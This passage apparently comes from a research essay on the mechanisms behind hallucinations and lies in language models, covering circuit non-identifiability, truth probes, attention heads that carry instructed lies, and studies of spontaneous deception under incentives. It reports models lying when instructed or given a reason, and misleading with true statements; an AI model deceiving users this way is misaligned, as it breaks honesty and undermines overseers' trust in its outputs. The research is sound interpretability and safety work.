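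### Twenty million versions of one circuit

A study of lobsters shows how much room there is for compensation. A small group of neurons in the lobster's stomach nervous system produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of neuron fire in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated this circuit with one pacemaker neuron and two followers, called LP and PY. They had five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, which makes 150 combinations. Seven connections linked the neurons. Four of these could have any of five strengths and three could have any of six, from zero (no connection) to strong enough to overwhelm the receiving neuron:

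5⁴ × 6³ × 150 = 20,250,000 circuits

The team simulated all of them. The neurons fired in the right order in 4,047,375 circuits, or 20%. The researchers then compared 15 features of each rhythm, such as the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. All 15 fell within the natural range in 452,516 circuits, or 2.2%. These circuits included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven connections took every strength from zero to the maximum.

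The circuits varied widely even under a strict standard for similarity. Prinz and colleagues picked three circuits, with fast, medium and slow rhythms, and looked for others that matched each one to within 10% on all 15 features. They found 534, 633 and 207 matches respectively, and within these groups most connections still varied over their full range.

The connection from LP to PY was the exception. Its strength exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the successful circuits, although the simulation allowed values up to 100. This connection is also weak in real lobsters. So one requirement held across hundreds of thousands of circuits with otherwise very different settings.

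These circuits do well on the Official Recipe. Their connection strengths are relevant to the rhythm, since nearly 98% of the combinations failed to produce a realistic one. The circuits also differ far more in these strengths than in their rhythms. It is harder to say whether they are different realizers. They contain the same three types of neuron, and in most of them the pacemaker inhibits followers that fire when they recover, so at a coarse level of description they are one mechanism with different settings. But a strength of zero removes a connection, and two circuits with different wiring are better candidates for two mechanisms.

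Real nervous systems may vary less than the simulations. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether a database of simulated circuits can establish how animals are built. The amount of variation also depends on how the rhythm is defined. In a later simulation study, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, a loose definition allowed ten firing patterns, and the simulated circuits produced eight of them. A stricter definition left only one pattern, but seven of the 15 settings still spanned over 94% of their allowed range. Defining a false answer more precisely may similarly remove some of the apparent variety in its mechanisms, but not all of it.

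### Between models

Swapping the positions of two neurons in a model's MLP, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every answer the same. Two models' use of neurons in different positions therefore can't show that their falsehoods have different mechanisms. Neither can differences in the number of neurons or their exact activations, as long as the steps of the computation are the same.

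Two mechanisms for the same kind of falsehood must differ in at least one step of the computation that produces it. Suppose models A and B both invent a birthday for someone who doesn't exist, A because it mistakes the name for one it knows and B because its threshold for answering is low. If researchers lower the activations of the features for known names to the values they have for names the model declines to discuss, A should stop inventing birthdays and B should continue.

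Under the excess condition, researchers should also check whether the two models invent birthdays for the same kinds of names. If A does so only for names that resemble famous ones, while B does so for any name, the models differ in behavior as well as mechanism. Researchers should then consider splitting the invented birthdays into two kinds, instead of counting them as one kind with two mechanisms.

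### Between domains

A model that invents both birthdays and court rulings needs different information for each, so some of the parts involved will differ even if the errors arise in the same way. Researchers can estimate how much of the difference is due to subject matter by comparing the parts behind true answers. Suppose the sets of parts behind true birthdays and true rulings have a Jaccard overlap of 0.30. If the sets behind the false answers overlap by 0.28, they differ by little more than the sets behind the true ones. An overlap of 0.05 would suggest that the errors arise differently in the two domains, provided that repeated searches within each domain give stable sets.

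An intervention would be more informative. Suppose setting part P to the value it has when the model declines to answer prevents 60 of 100 invented birthdays, but only two of 100 invented rulings. The rulings might have a separate mechanism, or another part, Q, might register whether a case is familiar, just as P does for people. If adjusting Q prevents 60 of the invented rulings, the model uses different parts for the same step in the two domains. This possibility is one reason the failure of hallucination neurons to transfer between domains doesn't show that each domain has its own mechanism.

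### Between occasions

One model might even produce the same falsehood through a different mechanism each time it receives the same prompt. The philosopher Terence Horgan similarly suggested that different kinds of neural state might realize the same kind of mental state in one person, even at a single moment.

When the answer is the first word the model writes, the mechanism can hardly vary between runs on the same prompt. The network performs the same computation each time, apart from tiny rounding differences, and gives "Sydney" the same probability. Only the random draw then determines whether it names Sydney or Canberra as Australia's capital.

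A model that reasons in writing before it answers can reach the same false answer by different routes, because each randomly sampled token changes the text it reads next. Asked for Australia's capital, it might answer Sydney once after writing that Sydney is the country's largest city and inferring that it must be the capital, and another time after writing, falsely, that the Australian parliament meets there. Researchers could insert a correct sentence about the parliament at the same point in both texts and let the model continue. If this corrects only the second answer, the two errors probably came about differently. If it changes neither answer, the written reasoning may have had little effect on them, and one mechanism could have produced both errors despite the different texts.

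### Path reuse and path compression

In *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trace what they call reasoning hallucinations to two mechanisms, which they say together provide a unified explanation. They represent knowledge as a graph, with people or things as points and the relations between them as arrows, so reasoning means finding a path along the arrows. They trained small transformers from scratch on artificial graphs, so they could check every step of every answer.

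Path reuse occurs when a model follows a path it has memorized and ignores the prompt. For example, the prompt gives an arrow from John to Kim and another from Kim to Scott, and asks for a path from John to Scott. The model goes straight from John to Scott, using an arrow that it learned in training but that isn't in the prompt. In an experiment with a graph of ten points, the model's early answers often used arrows that were in the graph but not in the prompt. When it trained on 20% of the available examples, it eventually learned to use only the arrows in the prompt. With 0.1%, the errors persisted no matter how long it trained.

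Path compression occurs when a model skips a step. For example, after learning that arrows lead from David to John and from John to Kim, it goes directly from David to Kim, although no such arrow exists. Dai and colleagues studied this in graphs of 1,000 points divided into communities, without giving any arrows in the prompt. Accuracy rose and then fell as training continued, from 1.0 to 0.98 in a graph with 10 communities and from 0.97 to 0.85 in one with 50. In the graph whose errors they analysed in detail, the most common mistake was to jump to a point three steps away. They suggest that the model confuses points that often appear in the same path with points that are directly connected.

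More training reduces path reuse, given enough data, but increases path compression. A researcher who had studied only path reuse might therefore conclude that more training reduces reasoning hallucinations, which is false of path compression. Dai and colleagues reduced path compression with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for using arrows that exist. The same reward couldn't correct path reuse, because the arrows in those errors do exist.

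On the Official Recipe, path reuse and path compression are two kinds of error, not one kind with two realizers. In path reuse the model contradicts the prompt, and in path compression it contradicts the facts it learned, so the errors differ in what goes wrong as well as in how. Dai and colleagues have unified only the description, since both errors are departures from a valid path in a graph.

Both kinds of error may share a single mechanism at the level of function. In each, a strong association from training seems to outweigh a constraint, which is the prompt in one case and the absence of an arrow in the other. Researchers could test this by making two points appear together more often in the training data, which should make both kinds of error more common at those points. The evidence so far comes from the models' outputs at different stages of training, not from interventions on the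 models' internal parts.

Dai and colleagues found that path compression increased during training in three architectures, LLaMA-2, Qwen-2 and Mixtral, and they attribute the increase to the training data rather than to any particular architecture. This supports the view that the models' errors have a shared cause, but models with the same training data and the same errors may still process the data differently.

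### Whether multiple realizability limits mechanistic research

Some AI safety researchers argue more generally that a network can represent the same concept with many patterns of activity and produce the same behaviour through many mechanisms. They conclude that tracing causes inside the network is of limited use for predicting and controlling what it does.

How far this follows depends on whether a kind of falsehood is multiply realized or only multiply realizable, because a model that could lie by another route may never do so. The number of routes matters too, since researchers could study three of them separately but not three million. Even millions of realizers may share a requirement, like the weak connection from LP to PY, which Prinz and colleagues discovered by studying the circuit's parts. Fodor himself saw no conflict between multiple realization and mechanistic explanation, since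 he expected each case to have a mechanism and denied only that all of them would have the same one.

The argument is stronger against safeguards than against explanations. Suppose a company finds a circuit that produces 95 of the 100 lies a model tells in a test, and switches it off. If the model later learns to lie by another route, the explanation of those 95 lies is still correct, but the safeguard no longer works. To guarantee that the model won't lie, the company would have to block every route it could come to use.

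### Same function, different parts

Multiple realizability can thus refute a one-mechanism claim about parts without refuting a claim about function. Gao and colleagues make a claim about parts, that a small set of neurons is behind hallucination, and a claim about function, that those neurons carry over-compliance. If a second model hallucinated with unrelated neurons, the claim about neurons would not hold for models in general, but over-compliance might still be responsible in both.

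Describing a mechanism by its function is legitimate only if the description could turn out to be false. "The model selects a wrong answer" is true of every false answer and predicts nothing about any of them. Researchers could, however, test the claim that five models all invent answers because a signal of unfamiliarity is too weak to start a refusal. They would locate the signal separately in each model, strengthen it within its ordinary range, and check whether the model invents fewer answers. They would need good evidence that they had found the right parts of each model, since several incompatible explanations may pass the same tests on one model.

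If the change makes invented answers much rarer in all five models without making correct answers rarer, the result supports the claim, even if the signal involves four neurons in one model and a direction spread over thousands in another. If the change works in three models and does nothing in the other two, those two probably invent answers in some other way. The researchers could still say that all five "fail to refuse", but that would only describe the behavior they set out to explain.

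## Many circuit explanations that fit the same model

Non-identifiability occurs when several incompatible explanations of the same model pass the same tests. For example, researchers might have two accounts of how a model invents a birthday. The accounts contradict each other, so at most one is true, but both pass every test the researchers have run. This differs from multiple realization, in which two models invent birthdays through different mechanisms.

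Multiple realizability means that models can produce the same behavior through different mechanisms, whereas non-identifiability means that the available evidence doesn't settle which mechanism a model uses. Either can occur without the other. Researchers might know for certain that the two models invent birthdays through different mechanisms. Or every model might invent birthdays in the same way, and researchers might be unable to work out which way that is. A new experiment can remove non-identifiability, but it can't remove a real difference between two mechanisms.

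### Two circuits for one small network

Consider a network with two inputs, *x* and *y*, which can each be 0 or 1, and three hidden neurons:

- *p* is 1 if at least one input is 1.
- *q* is 1 only if both inputs are 1.
- *r* is a duplicate of *p*, with its own connections to the inputs.

The network outputs 1 if *p* + *r* − 2*q* is greater than 0, and otherwise outputs 0.

| *x* | *y* | *p* | *q* | *r* | *p* + *r* − 2*q* | Output |
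|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, a function known as XOR. If we delete *r*, the remaining circuit of *p* and *q* still gives the right output every time. So does the circuit of *r* and *q* if we delete *p*. One researcher could report that the mechanism consists of *p* and *q*, and another that it consists of *r* and *q*. Their circuits are equally accurate and small, but both would be wrong about the intact network, where *p* and *r* both contribute.

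A researcher who has identified *p* and *q* may still not know how the output neuron combines them. It might compute "*p* and not *q*" or "exactly one of *p* and *q*". These differ only when *p* is 0 and *q* is 1, which never happens, because *q* is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and then *p* is 1 too. If we forced that combination, the output would be 0, which fits "*p* and not *q*". But no ordinary input puts the network in that state, so the experiment fails the matching condition and provides no evidence about how the network computes its ordinary outputs.

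### Listing every explanation

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could list a large share of the possible explanations and test each one. They tried two strategies that researchers use on larger models:

- Where-then-what: find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour by itself, then work out which logical operation each of its neurons performs.
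- What-then-where: start with an algorithm, such as "at least one input but not both", then look for neurons that carry out its steps. To test a candidate location, the team patched those neurons' values from one run into another and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted.

Explanations multiplied in four ways. The table gives the results for one network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

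| What researchers want to know | Answers that passed perfectly |
|---|---|
| Which circuit computes XOR? | 85 circuits |
| What do the neurons in a circuit compute? | 536 interpretations per circuit, on average |
| Which algorithm does the network use? | Both of the two the team tried |
| Where in the network is the algorithm? | 159 locations for the two algorithms together |

Larger networks allowed more explanations. As the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 under where-then-what and from 8 to 3,700 under what-then-where. No network had exactly one explanation under the first strategy, and fewer than 2% did under the second.

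These counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. In another XOR network, four of 56 candidate formulas fitted. Two of them were "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)". Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude trivial variations, but they located both formulas in the same neurons, so the two are one algorithm in different notation. Other differences are real, since either of two neurons in the same network could serve as the one that computes "at least one", just as *p* and *r* can in the example above.

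These results are hard to extrapolate to language models. When the team trained networks on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell as they added functions, up to about four. A language model performs far more tasks, which may reduce the number of explanations that fit it, but it also has far more parts, which may increase that number.

### Different settings, different conclusions

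Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can check whether different search methods lead to the same conclusion. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) does this for GPT-2 small on the task of completing a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. The motivation is legal, since the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and such a document is of little use if a second competent analyst would write one that contradicts it.

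Mahale varied seven choices, including the search method, the way of switching off connections, the score for judging a circuit and the required quality. Every option came from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit of the required quality. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a claim about whether it lies mainly in early, middle or late layers and whether it involves few or many components.

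The flip rate is the share of pairs of analyses whose claims differ. If three analyses place a behaviour in early layers and a fourth places it in late layers, three of the six pairs differ, so the flip rate is 50%. Mahale's flip rate was 73.2%. The most common claim, made in 41.1% of the analyses, was that many components in early layers are responsible. The next most common, made in 28.5%, was that a few components in late layers are responsible. Requiring every analysis to use the same score reduced the flip rate only to 59.4%.

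Much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. A third of the circuits had ten connections, while more than a quarter had 10,000. Among circuits of the same size, the flip rate was 27%, compared with 42% for equally large random sets of connections. Circuit discovery therefore finds something about the model that random selection doesn't. But 27% is still a lot, and almost all of it is disagreement about which layers are involved.

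Mahale also checked whether the circuits behave alike despite their different parts. Their agreement on which sentences they completed correctly was barely above chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Mahale infers that they are not one mechanism described in different words. This inference is weak for the smallest and largest circuits. Accuracy rose with size from 51% to 95%, so the smallest circuits were close to guessing and would disagree whatever they had in common, while the largest made few errors to compare.

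Méloux and colleagues found many explanations that pass the same test. Mahale found that different explanations do best on different reasonable tests. These are separate problems, but both make it hard to tell from a single study which explanation is right.

### What carries over to false statements

Neither study concerned false statements, so their numbers don't apply to hallucination or lying, but the lesson about method does. A team that finds one circuit for invented birthdays doesn't know how many others would have passed the same tests, and may have found this one because of a setting that nobody thought important. The unstable selection of hallucination neurons is an example. The team could repeat the search with other defensible settings and report how often it reaches the same conclusion.

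*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes an experiment closer to false statements. Small models correctly answered questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" ("Scar"). Yavuz then set 12 selected neurons to the values they had when the models were asked who the main character is, and the models usually answered "Simba" instead. Doing the same with 12 random neurons never had this effect.

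Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. Four neurons were enough to make Qwen3-1.7B prefer "Simba". In that model, two sets with no neuron in common could each reverse the preference on three of the ten questions where the full group worked. The same was true of seven of ten questions in Llama-3.2-1B and seven of eight in Gemma-3-1B.

Such alternatives were more common when the model had only a slight preference for the right answer (13 of 15 cases) than when its preference was strong (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the cutoff between slight and strong after seeing some of the results. If the pattern holds, a wild guess about a birthday may have no unique set of responsible neurons, because many small changes would have tipped the model towards a different date. Researchers would be more likely to find a unique set behind a confident error.

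Models also make this kind of error without any intervention. When asked for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set, some answered "Denmark". But Yavuz's experiments started with correct answers and caused the errors by intervening on the neurons. Nobody has shown that these neurons also produce the errors models make on their own.

### When another part takes over

Redundancy can also hide a working part. In 2022, Wang and colleagues found attention heads in GPT-2 that do little until researchers switch off the heads that normally supply the right name. These backup heads then supply it instead. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated an attention layer of a model that was recalling facts, a later layer compensated. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off parts at random and might teach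 a network to cope with damage.

Suppose part P adds 4 points to the score for "Sydney" when a model wrongly names it as Australia's capital. When researchers switch P off, the contribution of a later part, Q, rises from 0 to 3. The score falls by only 1 point, so P's contribution seems to be a quarter of its actual size. If the researchers also hold Q at 0, the score falls by the full 4 points.

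*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) identifies three important connections in GPT-2 for the task about Mary and John. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%, below the 50% that guessing would give. A researcher who tested connections one at a time would have dismissed all three as unimportant.

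Chen and colleagues distinguish such redundancy from the Hydra effect, in which a backup is mostly inactive until something fails. They believe that several circuits for this task are active all the time. This difference affects how we explain a particular falsehood. If Q was inactive when the model said "Sydney", P produced the answer and Q would have produced it only in P's absence, but if both were active, both contributed. Researchers can test this by switching P off and checking whether Q's activity rises.

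Anyone who blames self-repair for a failed ablation, such as the one on hallucination neurons, should have to find the part that takes over.

### Accepting what works

Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic response to non-identifiability, which is to accept any explanation that lets people predict and control the model. Physicists similarly use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

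Explanations that predict the same ordinary behaviour can predict different results from interventions. Someone who thinks the circuit consists of *p* and *q* will expect the small network to stop computing XOR when *p* is removed, but it won't, because *r* is still there. An explanation may therefore be good enough for detecting false statements but not for preventing them. People who accept an explanation only because it is useful also have no grounds for calling it *the* mechanism.

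Large laboratories have also become more pragmatic, though apparently for other reasons. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding models' mechanisms and now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey cites the need to investigate misbehaviour by current models and the worry that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Google DeepMind's team had already turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to an approach that Smith and colleagues (December 2025) called pragmatic interpretability in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

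Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is more hopeful about the older aim, and proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons even in very large models. If so, each neuron would have fewer plausible interpretations. But we still wouldn't know whether *p* or *r* belongs in the explanation, since both neurons are easy to understand.

### Demanding more

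A stricter response requires an explanation to pass several independent tests. Méloux and colleagues suggest that it should account for every part of the network and give a causal justification for each part it leaves out. That rules out both two-neuron circuits in the example, because each omits a neuron that affects the output when its duplicate is off. It leaves only the circuit of all three neurons, which is the correct one and which a preference for the smallest circuit would have eliminated.

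Yavuz shows how a second test can expose a misleading result. Switching off 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B reduced its preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while switching off random neurons did almost nothing. The effect carried over to new questions. But replacing the neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals changed nothing, because the values were nearly the same for every country. The model depends on these neurons for this kind of question, but there is no sign that they carry information about any particular capital. They would be a background condition in an explanation of why the model named the wrong city.

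More than one circuit can still pass when more tests are added. Chen and colleagues searched for a second circuit while penalizing any reuse of connections from the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, a Jaccard overlap of 4.1%. Both were small and chose the right name every time, and without either one, the rest of the model did no better than chance. Tests can also disagree about the same circuit. In Mahale's experiment, the choice of score affected the claim more than any other choice did, so a circuit that passes on one score may fail on another.

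### Looking for what the explanations share

The remaining option is to collect many explanations that pass and see what they have in common. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for a simple copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked different, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the word groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, the researchers trained small models to use two different rules, and their method detected the difference. The 75 circuits are therefore probably different samples of the same computation within each model.

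Chen and colleagues conclude the opposite, that a task has many distinct mechanisms and no indispensable core, but some of their own results suggest otherwise. When they removed the first of their two circuits from the model, 93% of the second circuit's connections were still in place, yet accuracy was only 46%. Either the 96 connections that the two circuits share are essential, or the model's remaining connections interfere with the second circuit. They also found 20 circuits that had only 11 connections in common, out of 7,382 in total. A core of 11 connections, found by intersecting circuits this way, was over 90% accurate by itself.

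The parts that circuits share don't always explain the model's behavior on their own. The two circuits for the XOR network share only *q*, which can't compute XOR alone. Both circuits also detect whether at least one input is on, but they use different neurons to do it. Researchers should therefore compare what the circuits do as well as which parts they contain. They should also expect some shared parts to be background conditions, such as a connection that brings in the prompt.

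The parts that all the explanations share can also depend on how researchers define the phenomenon. Removing three core connections from the 20 circuits cut their average accuracy to 52%. But when Chen and colleagues separated the sentences by the order in which the two people are introduced, they found good circuits for each order that used none of the three. Similarly, a core shared by all circuits for invented answers might disappear when researchers study birthdays and court rulings separately.

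## Whether lying has a mechanism of its own

Calling a false answer a lie rather than an error requires evidence that the model represents the truth and that an instruction or incentive to mislead explains the answer. If a misinformed model is told to deceive the user and says Sydney is Australia's capital, but would have said the same without the instruction, it has made an ordinary error.

Researchers can test whether the instruction explains the answer by removing it and asking again. The usual evidence about what the model represents is also behavioural. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) follows the standard of Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models. Under this standard, a statement is a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently asserts when not under pressure to lie. The standard is harder to apply to models that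 researchers have trained to lie, because the training may have changed what the model represents as well as what it states. The paper cites Cooney and colleagues (2026), who found that such models often don't hold the belief they deny.

Deception is also broader than lying. The seller of a crashed car can mislead a buyer by answering, truthfully, that it passed its last inspection. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some reliably mislead without stating anything false. A mechanism for deception in general might therefore not be a mechanism for lying, and many experiments don't separate the two.

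### Reading beliefs off a probe

Many researchers have tried to use a model's internal activity to determine what it represents as true. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated two such attempts and raised three doubts about them.

Their first doubt is that a probe may detect something that only correlates with truth. They trained probes on LLaMA 30B, using true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. The probes were 81–83% accurate on scientific facts, which had been left out of the training. Accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing, on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original facts and a separate set of negated sentences to the training raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53–60%.

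Training on more negated sentences might fix this failure, but Levinstein and Herrmann expect others like it. Researchers can train probes only on sentences whose truth nobody disputes, and nearly all of those are also commonly believed and easy to verify online. A probe that detected either property would score about as well as one that detected truth.

The second doubt concerns Burns and colleagues' method, which needs no labels. It searches for a probe whose scores for a sentence and its negation add up to 1, as the probabilities of the two should. In the repeat experiment, the probes met this condition almost perfectly but were only 50–57% accurate. At the model's last layer, they had mostly learned to detect negation, with an average score of 0.97 for sentences without it and 0.04 for sentences with it. The condition can't single out truth anyway, because the probability that a sentence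 is both true and commonly believed also adds up to 1 with the probability that it isn't.

Even an accurate probe may not detect what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The forecaster predicts prices perfectly by reversing the uncle's advice. These predictions depend entirely on the uncle, but the uncle believes the opposite and invests accordingly. A probe might similarly extract a correct verdict that the model never uses.

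None of this shows that models have no beliefs. A model trained to predict text may track the truth because doing so improves its predictions, just as evolution selected humans for reproduction and produced creatures that often track the truth. In a later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for a belief-like representation, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

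- Accuracy: it is mostly right about things the model should know.
- Coherence: it respects logic and doesn't change when someone rephrases the sentence.
- Uniformity: researchers can read it in the same way across subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it in deciding what to output.

The uncle's case fails the requirement of use. Marks and Tegmark tested for use by asking models whether statements were true, then altering the activity along a supposed truth direction to see whether the models' verdicts got worse. *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler that addresses the failure on negations. They found one direction for truth in general and another that depends on whether a sentence is negated. Separating the two allowed them to sort true statements from false ones, whether or not the statements were negated.

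Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help a deceiver as much as they help an honest speaker, so a model can be using a belief even when its output contradicts that belief.

### Twelve heads that stop instructed lies

Huan and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that turn a known truth into a lie. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct factual questions, either directly or with an instruction to lie. In a chat model, a few fixed tokens between the question and the answer mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. The model computes an activity vector at each of these template tokens, though they have no content of their own.

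The researchers first converted the activity at each layer into a guess at the next token, as if that layer were the last. When they told the model to lie about Australia's capital, late layers at the question mark favoured "Canberra". At one of the template tokens that followed, the guesses were divided between New York, Sydney and Perth, and at the last template token the model settled on Melbourne. The model also forms answers early when it is truthful, so early guesses are not specific to lying. But "Canberra" appeared before the false answers, which is some evidence that the model had retrieved the truth.

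They then switched off parts of the model and scored its lies, averaging over 200 examples. The results suggest a sequence:

1. Around layer 10, the template tokens take in the subject of the question, such as "Australia".
2. Around layers 11 and 12, they take in the words that ask for a lie.
3. MLPs at the template tokens, roughly in layers 1 to 15, help form the lie. Without some of them, the model often told the truth.
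4. Around layer 13, the last token reads the result.

The same kinds of ablation at the template tokens had much less effect when the model was answering truthfully.

Finally, the researchers searched all 1,024 attention heads. They found the head whose removal reduced lying most, then the head whose removal along with the first reduced it most, and so on. They used questions that the model almost always answered correctly when asked directly and almost always answered falsely when told to lie. With 12 heads removed, the probability of a wrong answer fell to about what it was without the instruction to lie. Because they measured lying by the probability of the correct answer, removing the heads must have restored correct answers and not just garbled the lies. They found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-7B, where a few heads had most of the effect.

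Removing the 12 heads prevented lies but not ordinary errors, which suggests that the two have different mechanisms. But the model's ordinary error rate on these questions was below 10%, so a drop in errors would have been hard to detect. A better test would be to remove the same heads on questions the model can't answer and count the invented answers.

Huan and colleagues also compared the activity behind truthful answers, hallucinations and lies, and found that hallucinations were generally closer to truthful answers than lies were. However, the truthful answers and hallucinations came from prompts that asked for a correct answer, while the lies came from prompts that asked for a false one, so the distance between the groups may reflect the difference in prompts.

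### Lying or following instructions

When the 12 heads are turned off, the model answers as if nobody had told it to lie. We would expect this if the heads produce lies, but also if they carry instructions of any kind to the answer. Comparing lies with truthful answers can't separate these explanations, because the truthful answers are responses to plain questions, which contain no instruction to depart from the usual answer.

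*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the second explanation plausible. They copied the weights of individual parts from a model trained to follow instructions into a counterpart without that training. They conclude that parts in early layers supply information about the instruction, attention heads in middle layers gather and route it, and later parts carry it out. Some of the most influential heads for lying in Llama-3.1-8B are in layers 13 and 15 of 32, the middle layers where we would expect such routing.

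Huan and colleagues checked a related intervention for side effects. When the model was instructed to lie, steering it with an honesty direction raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60%. Steering lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, only from 61.3% to 59.7%. But a model can do well on MMLU without following any unusual instruction, so this result doesn't rule out damage to instruction-following.

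The missing control is an instruction that changes the model's usual answer without asking it to lie. The table shows how ablating the heads should affect the model's answers to four prompts about Australia's capital, all of which it normally answers with "Sydney".

| Addition to the prompt | If the heads serve lying | If the heads serve instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the user a lie | "Canberra" | "Canberra" |
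| Name the largest city instead | "Sydney" | "Canberra" |
| Suggest a wrong option for a quiz | "Sydney" | "Canberra" |
| You gain if the user gets this wrong | "Canberra" | "Sydney" |

When the prompt asks for the largest city, the model gives the same word as in the lie, but the answer is true. The quiz prompt produces a falsehood that misleads nobody, because the person who asked for it knows it is wrong. If ablation restores "Canberra" for the quiz but doesn't change the largest-city answer, the heads probably help produce deliberate falsehoods, whether or not anyone means to deceive. If it restores "Canberra" for all four prompts, the heads may carry any information that should change the usual answer.

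Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, shows that such a control matters because heads can have a large, repeatable effect on a task without being specific to it. In GPT-2 small, Huang chose the five heads whose removal most harmed a word-copying task. On new examples, removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. The chosen heads also mattered more for copying than for arithmetic, but random heads showed at least as large a difference in about 8% of draws, and in 27% when Huang repeated the experiment with more examples.

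GPT-2 never got the sums right in Huang's arithmetic task, so damage couldn't have lowered its accuracy. An experiment on lying should therefore use control instructions that the model normally obeys.

### Deceiving without an instruction

Outside the laboratory, models may deceive because they have an incentive to, without being instructed to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared this spontaneous deception with instructed deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each system prompt contained a fact, and the user then asked about it. In the instructed setting, the prompt also contained an instruction to be honest, to fabricate or to leave something out. In the spontaneous setting, it contained a reason to deceive but no instruction. The results on fabrication matter more for lying, because a model can leave something out without saying anything false.

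For each setting, Luikham computed a deception direction from the difference in activity between deceptive and honest cases. The cosine between the two settings' directions, measured at layer 35 over the tokens of the reply, was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 by chance. If each direction has a common component and an unrelated remainder, a cosine of 0.52 means that the common component makes up 52% of its squared length. At the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the cosines were only 0.05 and 0.01. Much of the overlap could therefore come from what deceptive replies have in common once the model is writing them.

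Probes trained on spontaneous deception were 98% accurate on instructed deception, but those trained on instructed deception were at most 89% accurate on spontaneous deception. The gap was much larger when the probes also had to classify the type of deception. Probes trained in the instructed setting correctly classified nearly all the honest replies, but only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

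Luikham also subtracted each direction while the model was writing. A second model scored the replies for deception from 0 to 100.

| Type of deception | No steering | Minus the instructed direction | Minus the spontaneous direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed fabrication | 92.8 | 6.9 | 37.8 |
| Instructed omission | 80.2 | 14.3 | 40.2 |
| Spontaneous fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Spontaneous omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 |

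The model seldom fabricated anything spontaneously, so Luikham looked separately at the few scenarios in which it had. Subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of the replies in those scenarios honest, compared with 86% for the spontaneous direction and 35% for random directions.

The instructed direction also suppressed deception that nobody had asked for, which is hard to explain if the direction only represents the instruction to deceive. But every scenario stated the relevant fact in the prompt, so a direction that makes the model more likely to repeat what its prompt contains would also have reduced all four kinds of deception. Researchers could distinguish this effect from honesty by using facts that the model learned in training and that the prompt doesn't state.

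The directions that steered best came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe detected spontaneous deception with only 53% accuracy. A direction can therefore control a behaviour at a point where a probe barely detects it, which is the reverse of the earlier finding about invented entities. These were also the directions with cosines near zero, so two almost perpendicular directions may suppress the same behaviour. However, Luikham steered at layers 19 to 32, where the angle may differ from the one at layer 35.

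### When a probe fails to transfer

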